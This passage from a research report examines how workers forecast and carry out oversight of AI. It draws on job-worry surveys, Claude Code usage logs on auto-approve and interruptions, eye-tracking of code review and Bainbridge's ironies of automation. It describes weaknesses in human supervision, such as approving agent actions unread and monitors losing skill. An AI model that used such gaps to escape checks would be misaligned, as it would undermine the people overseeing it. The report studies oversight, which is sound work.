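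Software has by far the most detailed forecasts, nearly all from experienced people. The 18 practitioners in Bosch and colleagues' study had between 10 and more than 40 years in the field. One, who works in financial analytics, described a "K-shaped" outcome in which AI makes senior engineers more productive but juniors less effective, because juniors don't understand the system well enough to check the AI's work. Specifying, verifying and signing are all senior work, so these roles could face the same problem as the call centres where juniors no longer learn to resolve difficult cases.

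Most of the organisations let this problem grow or left it unmanaged. A few were creating positions, such as "AI trainer" and "intelligence architect", or monitoring whether employees were losing skills, but none had a full training path. Juniors may also be losing informal help, as one senior engineer at Anthropic noticed: "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." This research largely omits juniors' own expectations. Balic's survey recorded only respondents' region, so its results can't be separated by experience.

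The forecasts also cover different periods. KPMG's executives looked two years ahead and the radiologists nearly ten. When Balic asked in 2025 about AI replacing programmers, 44% said it was already happening for simple tasks and 29% said it would take five to ten years for most programming tasks. Agents now finish software jobs that take a person a week, so five to ten years looks too long.

Forecasts without a date are harder to check. The energy consultant would release people once the company is confident in the system, but he didn't say how confident it must be or who would decide. An operator who hears this can't tell how long the job will last, and a manager who needs to cut costs can call the system ready at any time.

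## How do worries about being replaced affect these expectations?

People who oversee AI have a stake in how much oversight it needs. An operator who fears losing their job may insist that the machine will always need watching, or may give up on the job and look for another. Researchers have often measured how many workers worry about AI and asked what people expect their roles to become, but they have rarely studied how the two are related.

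### How many people worry

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned in March 2026 that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% eleven months earlier. With 800 employed respondents and a margin of error of 4.3 points, the rise is probably real. Most of the concern was mild, as only 10% were "very" concerned. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported a similar rise in Gallup's polling, up seven points in a year to 27% in September.

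The share of workers who expect to be replaced depends on how far ahead they look. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, a Gallup analysis by Makridis, found that about 19% of US workers in early 2026 thought technology was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026), based on a survey of 8,234 adults in June and July 2026, found that 37% of workers in Denmark, India, the UK and the US thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years. White-collar workers were more worried than manual and service workers (40% against 29%).

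Many more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in June, 71% expected fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%.

### Why people fear more for others than for themselves

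The 70% and the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll don't contradict each other, and part of the gap comes from the difference between the questions. If AI eliminated 15 of every 100 jobs and everyone ran the same risk, all 100 workers would be right to expect fewer jobs, and each would also be right to think they would probably keep their own.

In the monthly survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, respondents worried more on average about others losing their jobs than about losing their own. They worried most about junior colleagues. Over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60%. If they were right about juniors in general, more than half of all juniors would lose their jobs in that time.

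If everyone judged accurately and the sample matched the workforce, people would on average rate their own risk of being replaced the same as their peers'. Anthropic's respondents included many managers and heavy AI users, who may be safer than their colleagues. But people also tend to think misfortune is more likely to happen to others. In 1980, Neil Weinstein found that students rated their own chances of various bad events as lower than their classmates'.

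People also know their own work in more detail than other people's. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned tasks that need judgement, a sense of context and the ability to read a situation. A worker who does such tasks every day may not notice how many of them a colleague's job involves.

This tendency isn't universal. Jacobs found that workers in the UK and the US thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India thought the reverse. Jacobs's measure covers the economy and politics as well as jobs, and the Indian sample was mostly urban and educated. Still, if a fixed human bias caused the whole gap, the gap should have appeared in all four countries.

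### Two Anthropic studies that seem to disagree

Anthropic has published one study suggesting that people who hand more work to AI are more worried about it, and another that seems to contradict this.

Anthropic interviewed about 81,000 Claude users in December 2025, and one fifth of them voiced concern about economic displacement. A narrower "job threat" category covered people who saw their own role at risk. The share of people in this category rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in observed exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI already does according to usage data. At that rate, the share would be about 6.5 points higher in an occupation at 70% exposure than in one at 20%. This increase is modest, but people in the most exposed quarter raised the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

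Among people whose work was no slower with AI, those who reported the biggest speed-ups were the most likely to feel that their job was under threat. People whom AI had slowed down were worried too. Some were artists and writers who found it too rigid to help them but feared that its spread would leave them with less work.

For the 2026 survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions with Claude. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks in a year, and over a third expected it to manage most or nearly all of them. Yet only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within the year for any reason. Of those, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents.

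Users who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic. Anthropic calculated the share of each person's sessions that were "automated", meaning that Claude did the task with little input. People with a higher share expected AI to do more of their work, and were also more likely to expect it to improve their pay, their job security, their chances of finding a new job and the meaning of their work.

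The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because speed-up and delegation differ. A translator who goes over every paragraph with Claude may work three times as fast without ever having an automated session. The automated share is also a proportion of sessions, so someone who delegates five out of five scores higher than someone who delegates 15 out of 20. And a session in which the user keeps sending a draft back for changes counts as automated, so some of the "delegators" may be reviewing the work carefully.

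The two studies also measured different things. The interviewer didn't ask directly about job loss, so Anthropic counted the people who mentioned it anyway. The survey asked everyone about pay, security and four other aspects of work, and Anthropic compared the shares who expected a *positive* effect. A programmer can expect a better salary elsewhere and still think their current job is disappearing. The link with delegation was strongest for pay and for finding a new job.

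Self-selection may also contribute to the pattern, since people who like AI are probably more willing to hand things over to it. Anthropic found the same pattern among people who had used Claude for equally long, but length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm. The sample was also far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, against 4% of US employees, and 23% were managers, against 7%. Only 12% were women, and the sample excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

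In most rounds of Gallup's representative panel of US workers since 2023, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say they were very likely to lose their job. This result fits the interviews better than it fits Anthropic's linked survey, but it doesn't refute the survey, because Gallup compared frequent users with occasional ones and Anthropic compared frequent users with each other. Frequent users could be more worried than occasional users overall, while the frequent users who delegate most are the most optimistic.

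### Claiming a part of the job that will last

Workers worried about being replaced might reassure themselves, or their employers, by naming a part of the job that only a person can do. Experienced workers in Anthropic's linked survey did something like this. Compared with people in their first year, those with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks, by about 10 percentage points, and were more likely to say that AI can't build trust or manage people.

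Early-career workers, not experienced ones, were the most worried about losing their jobs, and they also said AI could do the largest share of their work. If fear led people to exaggerate their own importance, we'd expect the most worried workers to say AI could do the least. Early-career workers may have easier tasks, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it counts against the idea that fear is the main reason workers say they are needed.

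In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October, shortly after AI systems had solved several famous math problems. They asked about "proof digestion", their name for helping a community understand a proof after someone has formally validated it, including by giving talks, writing survey articles and contributing to textbooks. People would take on this role after losing the job of checking whether proofs are correct, since software can do the formal validation.

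Some respondents accepted the idea. One thought that the human role was shifting from solving to explaining, and that specialising in teaching might bring better job security. Others distrusted it. One wrote that the people promoting digestion mostly have tenure, and doubted that anyone would pay for it on a large scale. Professors had several times sent another respondent AI-generated proofs to check, and the respondent felt insulted because this "downgrades my role from collaborator to machine checker".

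If these comments are typical, the claim that humans will keep a lasting role comes more from senior mathematicians with safe jobs than from juniors who fear for theirs. The senior mathematicians may still want to protect their standing, but they may also be right, since a proof that nobody understands is of limited use to mathematicians.

### Asking for more review than the work needs

A reviewer who fears being replaced has a reason to exaggerate the need for review, but there is little evidence that reviewers do this. Workers in the study by Shao and colleagues often wanted more human involvement than the AI experts thought necessary, and clinicians have opposed letting AI prescribe without their sign-off. Both groups have jobs to protect, but they also know the work better than outsiders.

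Surveying people whose jobs are not at stake can help separate these motives. Quinnipiac asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only a human. Very few of these respondents read scans for a living, so people can strongly prefer human review without fearing for their jobs. If radiologists gave the same answer, that alone would not show that they were protecting themselves.

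Shao and colleagues asked workers to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment before rating how much they wanted AI to take over each task. Workers still leaned towards automation on almost half of the tasks. But every worker got this prompt, so without a comparison group, we can't tell whether thinking about job loss made them more cautious.

### Keeping know-how back

Catalini and colleagues describe a "codifier's curse," in which an overseer's corrections help train the overseer's replacement. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support worker who rewrites an AI reply to grant a customer a hardship exception. Engineers can use the rewritten reply to train the next assistant, which remains in use after the worker leaves.

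*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a large online survey experiment in which some full-time US workers were made aware that data from their work could train AI to copy their expertise. Those workers shared less of what they knew, out of concern for their careers. The information was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that it caused them to share less.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources worked through a simulated problem from their field. Software then turned each person's work into an "agent skill", a set of reusable instructions, and participants decided whether to release it to their organisation. Of the 31 told that human professionals would use the skill, one refused to share it, compared with seven of the 30 told that AI systems would use it.

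So few people refused that the size of the difference is uncertain. Five people in the AI group cited the worry of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Others objected that AI can't judge context or that the material was too personal. People in the AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that comes with being an expert.

Secrecy could also distort forecasts about oversight. When researchers ask workers which parts of their job will still need a person, they are asking what the AI hasn't yet learned. Experts who fear being replaced have a reason to answer vaguely, perhaps with a word like "judgement", which would make the forecast less detailed than it could have been. Neither experiment tested this.

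Ekelhart and colleagues point out that if a company organises its work through an AI assistant, a worker may be able to withhold know-how only by giving up the assistant's help.

### Avoiding AI, or hiding it

Fear of being replaced can lead people to avoid AI, but they seldom have to admit it. Many workers who don't use AI told Gallup in February 2026 that they preferred to work without it, objected on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy, as Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Any of these may be a worker's whole reason, or the worker may give it because it sounds more dignified than fear.

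The best experimental evidence concerns reputation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the economist David Almog had 450 remote workers categorise images with AI recommendations. Their chance of a longer contract depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see them using the AI, they relied on it less and did worse, because they feared that relying on it heavily would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Telling the evaluator about the workers' strong track record didn't remove the effect.

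These workers oversaw an AI in a small way by deciding whether to accept each recommendation, and some rejected good advice to look like capable overseers. A company that treats every override as proof that it needs human reviewers would count those rejections too. A worker who remembers them would also count them when a researcher asks how often the AI needs correcting.

Early-career mathematicians felt pressure both toward and away from using AI. One looked forward to no longer having to use it "shamefully" and alone. Another suspected that colleagues understate their use when they disclose it. Others had become more reluctant to share ongoing work, and one of them feared that someone would have an AI solve the problem first. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt compelled to by competition. The same worry about jobs can therefore lead one person to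 use AI more and another to use it less, and an average may not show either effect.

### Retraining or leaving

In the mathematicians' survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, though this doesn't mean they had decided to leave. Respondents mentioned moving into AI safety, studying something more applied, or carrying on while preparing for a change of career. They were volunteers recruited through department mailing lists and group chats, and Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check". Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

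Gallup's panel shows a smaller effect on behaviour in the wider workforce. Makridis compared each worker's answers over time and found that workers were 4.1 points more likely to be looking for another job when they thought their own was at least somewhat likely to disappear. They were also less engaged and more burnt out at those times.

Jacobs found a related pattern in people's attachment to their work. The survey offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A fifth refused every offer. Among the rest, workers who saw a greater threat from AI accepted lower offers, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. The effect was larger among people who value their work for its purpose or the company of others than among those who value it mainly for the pay. Jacobs warns that the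 cause is unclear, because a pessimistic person might both expect replacement and accept a lower offer.

A worker who has begun to detach emotionally from a job has less reason to argue that it will last. Departures can also change survey results even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 junior staff are pessimistic, and half of the pessimists leave. A survey a year later would find 35 pessimists among 65 people, so pessimism in the profession would appear to have fallen from 70% to 54%.

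### What would test cause

No experiment has yet shown that fear of replacement changes what people say about their future role in overseeing AI. The existing evidence bears on parts of that claim:

| Possible effect of worry | Strongest evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a lasting role | Written comments and comparisons by experience | The claims may be correct |
| Overstating the need for review | None that isolates worry | People without a job at stake also want review |
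| Withholding know-how | Randomised experiments | Fear of losing influence or control, as well as the job |
| Avoiding or hiding AI | A randomised experiment on visible use | The wish to look competent |
| Retraining or leaving | The same workers, compared over time | Trouble at the employer that causes both |

The last row also applies to Gallup's finding about managers. Workers who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven points less likely to fear displacement. Healthy companies may find it easier both to treat people well and to keep them, which could explain the link. Gallup also sells management advice, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

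One possible experiment would show workers the official estimate of how far machines could automate their occupation, then ask how much review AI output needs. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) used a similar design with managers at German firms. It asked them how far machines could automate various occupations, showed some of them the official estimates, and then asked all of them about their hiring and other plans. The question about review could come from *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), which asked managers to rate the importance of critical human review from 1 to 5.

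Telling people how much of their work AI can do both informs and frightens them. A translator who learns that AI can do 70% of her tasks might ask for less review because the AI is better than she thought, or for more because she is scared. If some translators ask for less and others for more, the average may not change.

A cleaner experiment would vary people's job security and keep the AI the same. A company could promise a random half of its reviewers that they won't lose their jobs to AI for three years, and make the same promise to the others after everyone has answered a questionnaire. Both groups would say how many hours a week they expect to spend checking AI output in two years, and what share of it needs checking. If the reviewers with the guarantee said less checking was needed, fear of being replaced was probably inflating the other group's answers. The promise would have to be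 credible, and reviewers might take it as a hint that the company expects to need them.

Such a study would need to be larger than Song and colleagues'. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of reviewers who want to check everything. A large consulting firm is already running a field experiment of roughly this kind, which Cullen registered as *Creating AI Coworkers* and which is due to run until July 2027. The firm's employees train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a random half receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. However, the experiment varies the reward for sharing knowledge, not the fear of losing the job.

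## Do people oversee AI the way they say they do?

Most developers say they closely watch their AI agents, yet usage logs record many sessions in which agents act without asking. Both can be true, because surveys count people while logs count sessions. However, when researchers have both asked people about their work and measured it, people's answers have sometimes been wrong without their realizing it.

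### What developers say about supervision

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% "rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot". The survey asked whether people currently allow agents to complete tasks without their intervention, and each possible answer came with a description:

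| Answer | What the person does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Reviews all output before the agent changes or opens any file | 36% |
| Rarely | Reviews most of the work and stops the agent frequently | 24% |
| Sometimes | Leaves the agent alone on simple tasks, halts it often on complex ones | 19% |
| Often | Leaves it alone on both, but monitors closely and stops it occasionally | 15% |
| Mostly | Lets it work for long periods without intervening | 6% |

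"Never" and "rarely" add up to 60%, not 63%. Rounding can't explain a three-point gap, so the 63% figure may come from a slightly different group of respondents.

Taken literally, "never" means checking before the agent even opens a file. Probably few people work like that, since nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more relaxed about agents that only read files. Some who chose "never" may have meant only that they are careful. Another 41% of Stack Overflow's respondents didn't use agents at work, and any of them who answered this question would naturally have picked "never".

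The respondents were also volunteers. In its invitation, *Human input needed* (2026), Stack Overflow asked readers whether they were still "human-in-the-loop" or had moved to "human-on-the-loop", a question that probably appealed to people with views on the subject. Stack Overflow reports that the share of people using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, but the 31% comes from its much larger annual survey. That survey's respondents are volunteers too, as Our World in Data (2026) notes, and the two groups may differ.

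In the news article *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, Salivio (2026) wrote that businesses remain reluctant to let agents act independently, although respondents were asked about their own workflows.

### What the logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from Claude Code and others through the company's API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own products.

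Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approve use among more experienced users as a gradual build-up of trust, and adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. Part of the rise may also come from lighter users dropping out of the comparison. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how many of them increased their use of it.

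Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The change is at the 99.9th percentile, where turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that people were giving the agent more autonomy as well as getting better models. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

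Newer logs from outside Anthropic show longer runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics, covers Claude Code use in spring 2026. The median run lasted about a minute, and one in a thousand lasted 94 minutes or more. Jellyfish has different users and counts idle time, so its figures don't prove that the longest runs doubled. One agent in its data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish saw the longest runs jump in length when a new model came out, then return to about 90 minutes.

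Jellyfish also measured supervision as the percentage of a run during which the person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest runs, compared with 9% of the short ones. Much of this difference comes from run length alone, since someone who types for two minutes is active for 67% of a three-minute run and 2% of a 94-minute run. A person who reads the agent's output without typing may also be counted as inactive. The 83% figure is therefore good evidence that people don't spend the longest runs giving instructions, but weak evidence about whether they are watching.

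Anthropic had Claude judge from context whether a person was involved in each of about a million individual actions taken through its API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which doesn't mean a person approved each of those actions. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

Humans were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who allow more autonomy, may also bring harder tasks.

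These shares could be too low, since a customer's employee may review the work in another program that Anthropic can't see. They also give extra weight to jobs with many steps, because Anthropic sampled actions, not jobs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and customer service, sales, finance and online retail for at most a few percent each. Readers therefore can't use the shares to work out how closely a bank or call centre supervises its agents.

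### Approving less and interrupting more

The same people use auto-approve more and interrupt more, but they aren't necessarily watching more closely than before. A person who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and so has little need to interrupt. Once they turn on auto-approve, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent while it works.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. Many practitioners expect this move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and heavy users of one coding tool seem to have partly made it already.

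Even with a higher interruption rate, people may correct the agent less often than they used to. Suppose a developer works through 20 turns a day and the agent asks for permission five times in each. If the developer approves 93% of the 100 requests, the rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code, that leaves seven refusals. With auto-approve and a 9% interruption rate, the same day has about two interruptions. The change is worthwhile if those two interruptions catch the important problems and most of the seven refusals were over minor ones. The interruption rate alone isn't enough to tell whether this is the case.

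Turns also differ in length. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of beginners' turns.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users had got enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in roughly 3% of turns.

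Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. A developer who relies on these questions is on call, much like a robotaxi company's remote assistant. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and a developer who waits for questions will miss mistakes the agent doesn't suspect it has made.

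### Who makes the decisions

Four months later, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who decides what in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

Both figures come from a language model that read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the person or to Claude.

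Suppose the owner of the refund shop asks Claude Code for a program that finds customers who reuse the same photograph. The owner decides to compare photographs across all accounts and to send suspicious claims to a clerk, while Claude decides to search only the last twelve months. The owner has made two of the three planning decisions, or 67%. The owner also chooses the programming language, which is the one the shop already uses, while Claude chooses the files, the folder layout, the image comparison method and the commands to run. The owner has therefore made one of the five execution decisions, or 20%.

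The method weights large and small decisions equally. Claude's twelve-month limit could let through a fraudster who is willing to wait, but it counts the same as the owner's choice to involve a clerk. Some decisions are also hard to assign. When Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks the second, a classifier could reasonably credit the decision to either Claude or the user, and offering such choices is Claude's most common reason for stopping.

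Anthropic checked its classifiers against the software's automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. This supports the model's sorting of work by type, but software can't record who made a decision, so the 70% and 20% figures depend much more on the model's interpretation.

They also leave out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, so people's share of decisions across all use is probably lower.

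The share of execution decisions a developer makes doesn't show how closely they oversee the work. A developer could read every line Claude writes, find nothing wrong, and end up with 0% of those decisions, or could dictate every file name and never check the result. The study therefore doesn't contradict the developers who told Stack Overflow that they review everything.

The volume of output makes that claim harder to believe for some sessions. Each prompt from a user whom the classifier rated as an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. At 240 words a minute, reading 3,200 words takes about 13 minutes, and code usually takes longer than prose. The time between the end of a turn and the user's next prompt would show how often users could have read that much, but other evidence would be needed to tell whether they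 did.

### How both sets of figures can be right

Imagine 100 developers. Of these, 63 never use auto-approve and run five sessions each in a week. The other 37 run 20 sessions each and use auto-approve in half of them. The first group produces 315 sessions and the second 740, of which 370 run on auto-approve. The auto-approved share is

370 ÷ (315 + 740) ≈ 35%

Even if every developer answered truthfully, a survey could find that 63% of them never use auto-approve while the log shows it in 35% of sessions.

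If the 37 heavy users then double their sessions and nobody changes their habits, the share becomes 740 ÷ (315 + 1,480), or about 41%. The log would appear to show growing trust in agents, but a second survey would give the same results as the first.

Real developers seem to follow a similar pattern. About a third of the people who described their setup to Stack Overflow ran more than one agent. Around 80% of this group used agents daily, compared with 54% of those running a single agent, so they made up about 42% of daily users. They would account for an even larger share of sessions.

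The published figures count different things, and each unit has a blind spot:

| Figure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 63% rarely or never leave agents on autopilot (Stack Overflow) | People | Heavy users count no more than light ones |
| Over 40% on full auto-approve (Anthropic, February) | Sessions by heavy users | The user may read everything afterwards |
| 9% interrupted (Anthropic, February) | Turns by experienced users | A long turn counts the same as a short one |
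| 73% with a person involved (Anthropic, February) | Single actions through the API | Review in other software |
| 70% of planning by people (Anthropic, June) | Decisions, averaged over sessions | Trivial and important decisions count alike |

The arithmetic is consistent with people reporting accurately, but it doesn't prove that they do. Some of the 63 might click "approve" without reading, as a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they do with requests they skim. A log would record those sessions as supervised, and the developers might sincerely describe them that way. To find out, researchers would need to compare people's answers about their review habits with the same people's sessions. Anthropic has already linked survey answers to sessions to study job expectations.

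### When people's accounts differ from measurements

Professionals tend to describe their AI use as more collaborative than usage data suggest. In Anthropic's December 2025 interviews with professionals, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation (working through tasks with them) and 35% as automation (doing tasks for them). In Anthropic's usage data from around the same time, 47% of conversations were classed as augmentation and 49% as automation.

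This comparison is suggestive at best, because the interviewees weren't the people in the usage data, and many of them probably used other companies' products too. The interviews also count each person once, however many conversations they had. And some collaboration happens outside the conversation. A teacher who asks for a worksheet in one message and then spends half an hour rewriting it in a word processor would call this collaboration, but it would appear as automation in the usage data. Still, people may also prefer to describe themselves as the one in charge, and the data can't rule that out.

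Eye tracking shows more directly how people review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, but people had written all of the code before October 2021, and the researchers had added faults to make the task realistic. They rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage labelled as AI-generated and others saw the same passage without a label. Any systematic difference in how people looked at it must therefore come from the label.

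Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled code, with the largest differences on complex passages. But they didn't scan it in finer detail, as measured by the length of the eye's jumps between resting points, which are shorter when people read closely. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

That statement is compatible with the eye data, since a person can apply the same criteria more slowly. But anyone who relied on the interviews alone would conclude that the label made no difference to most reviewers. The usual worry is that people pay less attention to AI output than they say, but these reviewers gave AI code more attention than their answers suggest. Part of the extra time may come from the label's design, which highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen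 participants used that prompt in their review.

The experiment tested how a label affects reviewers in a quiet room with a researcher present, so it doesn't show how long the same people would look at AI code on a busy workday. Khojah and colleagues also didn't score whether participants found the faults. They cite earlier work by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who thought a machine had written a change moved their gaze from the code to its tests. That is consistent with the behavior of the developers who treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.

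People can also misjudge how long their work takes. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew, and AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers thought AI had reduced their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

The trial measured speed, not oversight, but the time these developers misjudged included reading and correcting AI output. A survey answer such as "I spend an hour a day checking the agent" therefore deserves similar caution.

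METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers' tasks took 18% less time and the new developers' tasks took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, and struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high.

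The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but developers' self-reports may still be misleading. METR still warns that their estimates can be quite unreliable, and although agents have since become much more capable, they haven't made it easier for developers to keep track of time.

Some of the disagreement may come from asking about the wrong quantity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both their speed with AI and how much more value they create with it. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may feel that it saved two days, but if they would never have built the dashboard by hand, it saved no time, and the benefit is the value of the dashboard. Similarly, an overseer may spend more hours on review than last year because each review takes longer, or because agents now produce work that nobody would have done before.

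### Recording what people check

People can be honest about how they plan to use AI and still not foresee how their habits will change. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed 56 participants, mostly engineering students, seven short videos each and an AI's answer to a question about each one. Participants rated their trust in the AI, then chose whether they would reject its help on a similar task in future, use it and verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

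Participants chose verification in 59% of the 392 trials and full delegation in only 12%. Trust strongly influenced the choice but didn't fully determine it. Participants still wanted to verify in 37 of the 64 trials where they gave the highest possible trust rating.

Participants became more willing to delegate over the session, even after the researchers controlled for trust. The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each task, roughly tripling between the first and the seventh. The study can't separate the effects of growing familiarity and tiredness. A questionnaire that asked only how much people trust the AI would have missed the change.

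All of these choices were about a future task, so they are statements of intent. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose that researchers record "enacted delegation traces", meaning what a person hands over, what they check afterwards, and when they take back control. They haven't yet tried the method.

Claude Code's logs already capture much of what people hand over and when they interrupt. Checking is harder to record because people often do it by reading or in another program. At the refund shop, the software could record whether the clerk opened the customer's photograph before clicking "approve", and for how long. A clerk who knew this might open every photograph without looking, so the shop would also need to add a few false claims and see whether the clerk noticed them.

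## How well does human oversight work, and can it last?

A test with planted errors, like the false claims at the refund shop, can show whether people can do the checking they expect to keep doing. Researchers ran several such tests in 2026, and people missed or approved a large share of the planted errors. The results fit an argument that Bainbridge (1983) made about process plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*.

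### Why automation makes the remaining job harder

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A plant can install alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, and operators who have seen the system work for months won't be looking. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

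The operator also has to judge a machine that the company bought because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator does. Nobody can recheck such decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so in practice the operator can only ask whether they look acceptable.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may overcorrect like a beginner when they take back control. Knowledge of how the process behaves also develops only through use. The operator needs to know the current state of the process as well. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Emergencies are unusual, so they demand more skill than an ordinary shift, but an operator who mostly watches has had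 less practice.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the system manually for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that was not feasible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

Some of this doesn't carry over to AI agents. A person reviewing a finished document can often take an hour over it and doesn't have to watch a dial, so the half-hour limit is weak evidence about reading code. But a person reviewing an agent's work can easily settle for checking whether it looks acceptable, and can lose practice in doing that work themselves.

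### Finding errors in an agent's code

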